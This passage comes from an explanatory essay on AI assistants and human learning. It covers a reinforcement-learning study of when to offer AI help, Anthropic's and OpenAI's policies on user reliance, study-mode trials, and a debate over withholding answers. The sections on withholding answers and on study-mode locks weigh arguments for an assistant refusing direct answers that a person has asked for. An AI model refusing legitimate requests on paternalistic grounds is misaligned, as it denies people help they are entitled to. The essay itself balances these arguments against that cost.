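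The researchers first recorded how 142 people did when the program assigned these kinds of help more or less at random. They sorted the questions into 64 situations, according to the concept involved, whether the AI was right, what the person already knew, and the person's "need for cognition", meaning how much they like to think hard. The program then used reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards, to find the best kind of help in each situation. The reward was

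r = (1 − λ)p + λd,

where p is 1 if the person got the current question right, and d is 1 if they later got a question on the same concept right without help. With λ = 0 the program cares only about accuracy now, and with λ = 1 only about learning. The researchers also made a combined version with λ = 0.5.

Two experiments tested the results, the first on 316 new people and the second on 964 more. In both, the accuracy version led to more right answers than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. In the first, people who like to think hard got 75% of answers right, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI. In the second, people who like it less got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

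The program produced this apparent synergy using information that no real assistant has. It had data on which of the AI's answers were wrong, and it often gave no help on those questions. Each question had only two options, so an AI with that information could always recommend the right one. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic. Their results suggest that well-timed help could matter a great deal, but a hospital could expect a smaller gain.

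Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with the learning version than with the accuracy version, but in the second, larger experiment there was no significant difference. The learning version did not clearly beat constant recommendations with explanations in either experiment. The researchers suspect that people in the second experiment had too little practice, with 15 assisted questions instead of 21. They also point out that the explanations gave facts about exercises without showing how to weigh considerations against each other.

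People did not reliably judge their own progress. In the second experiment, those with a high need for cognition believed they had learned more from the accuracy and combined versions than from several others, but their test scores did not differ significantly.

Explanations without a recommendation helped people with a low need for cognition learn more than recommendations with explanations did, but those people also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Each explanation gave reasons in favor of one option, so it could still mislead people. A reviewer who has to judge an X-ray independently should therefore not see the AI's reasons before judging, even with its conclusion removed.

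Clicks can be a poor guide to a person's reason for taking part. When help was available on request, people with a low need for cognition opened it 21% of the time and the others 52%. A program that assumed anyone who didn't open the help wanted to work alone would probably misread many people who just don't go looking for information.

### What developers tell their general assistants

A general assistant serves trainees, hobbyists and everyone else, so its developer needs a policy that covers them all. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, describes acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. Claude should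 ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should still try to do it the user's way.

This version, which Anthropic released in January 2026 (Axios, *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026), compares healthy dependence on AI with relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. People can't check everything such a source tells them, but they have good reason to expect it to be right, and their trust ought to fall if it becomes unreliable. By this standard, the radiologist may rely on the AI for nodules if the hospital measures the AI's accuracy and tells her when it drops, for example after buying a new scanner.

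The Model Spec is OpenAI's policy document. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants responses to benefit users, not to pursue revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI wants this because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) also contains defaults that users or developers can override.

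The two policies would probably lead to the same help for a student who says, "Teach me this." They may differ for a student who asks only for answers every night. Anthropic gives Claude some room to consider whether the student would endorse this habit on reflection, while OpenAI's reasoning puts more weight on what the student asked for. Claude could therefore notice a harmful habit that the student has missed, but it could also lecture someone who is revising sensibly with an answer key.

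Both companies let businesses that build on their models limit what users can change. A hospital could use this to stop a reviewer from asking for the AI's answer early, though it would be safer not to send the answer to the reviewer's screen at all. A written policy does not guarantee that a model will follow it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution.

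### Study modes and the evidence for them

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer modes for learners. OpenAI's study mode, introduced in 2025, guides people with questions and hints instead of direct answers (The Decoder, *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT*). Anthropic had already introduced a similar Learning Mode for Claude (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*). OpenAI's own team admits that people can use the standard ChatGPT as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026).

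OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from the company's randomised study of more than 300 college students. Some could use one of two versions of study mode to prepare for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The others used online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, which would turn a score of 60 into 69. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

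The study counted every student with access to study mode, including those who barely used it, so it estimates the effect of offering the tool. It can't show whether withholding answers helped, because the control group had no AI and no group used ordinary ChatGPT. The gain may have come from having clear explanations on demand. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know whether such gains last. It is studying its new system for measuring learning over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

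Other evidence suggests that how students use an assistant matters more than whether they have one. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an assistant for econometrics students at a Chilean university and ran two randomised experiments with it. In *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning*, a summary for the research network J-PAL, he concludes that universities should consider how students use AI as well as whether they have access to it.

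An assistant can guide people and still answer their questions. In another randomised trial, OpenAI compared access to ChatGPT, an exercise in critical thinking, and both together. Students given both ChatGPT and the exercise scored about as well as those with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas were as varied as those of students who did only the exercise. They also questioned assumptions more often.

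### Whether an assistant should withhold answers

People who want assistants to withhold answers fear dependence. FutureEd, which covers education policy, describes growing evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, and that this "cognitive surrender" is becoming common. The argument for withholding answers assumes that getting answers on request reduces learning, that people do not notice the loss, and that they would care if they did. The finding that Turkish pupils learned less with ordinary GPT-4 supports the first two assumptions. If all three hold, a request for the answer is poor evidence of what the person would want on reflection.

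Critics say withholding help is paternalistic because it overrides people's choices for their own good. An assistant knows little about someone's life. A person who asks for a worked solution may already understand the method, or may be caring for a sick child and have only an hour left. Refusing also has downsides, and Anthropic's constitution makes the general point that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. The refusal may not work either, since the person can open another chatbot.

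The objection about paternalism applies only when the assistant withholds an answer for the sake of the person asking. The X-ray reviewer waits for the AI's opinion because patients need an independent check. A school can forbid help in an exam because employers and universities rely on the grade. Neither case overrides anyone's choice about their own life, so the dispute is about people like the hobbyist, or an adult learning a language for pleasure. For them, the third premise is the weak one, because some adults want to learn and others want the result, and an assistant that assumes either will be wrong about many of them.

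### When the purpose changes midway

The trainee might be practising on old X-rays in a study mode when a nurse brings in a new image of a patient who is struggling to breathe. No senior doctor is free, and the trainee types, "Just tell me what this shows." The assistant should tell her at once, because replying with a question to help her learn could harm the patient.

Suppose a student turns on study mode in the afternoon because he wants to understand his physics homework. At 11 p.m., with the deadline at midnight, he types the same sentence. Nina Patel, an instructional-design expert quoted by Outlook Business, warned that students under deadline pressure may opt out of study mode if nothing locks them in. Someone worried about dependence would say he is giving in to the temptation he wanted protection from, but someone else could say he now has a new and perfectly good reason for asking.

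An assistant that always holds to the person's original purpose fails the trainee, but one that always follows the latest request leaves the student without protection at the moment he wanted it. The trainee's case is easier because the context shows what has changed. The image comes from the emergency department, and someone else's health depends on the answer. The student's message doesn't show whether he has changed his mind or is only tired.

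A reasonable solution is to let the student decide in the afternoon how hard it should be to leave study mode. He might choose to get one more hint before any full answer, or a reminder of why he turned the mode on. If he still wants the answer after that, he should get it, unless his school has set the limit for a graded assignment. This respects both his earlier decision and his later one better than a permanent lock or a mode he can leave with one sentence. However, a student in a real hurry loses a minute, and nobody seems to have tested how much such a small delay protects learning.

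A person's reason can also change from wanting the answer to wanting to learn. At the end of her shift, the radiologist may wonder whether she would have found the nodule without the AI. She can't test herself on that X-ray because she now knows where the nodule is. The assistant can find an archived X-ray of another patient with a nodule behind the collarbone and mix it with several normal ones.
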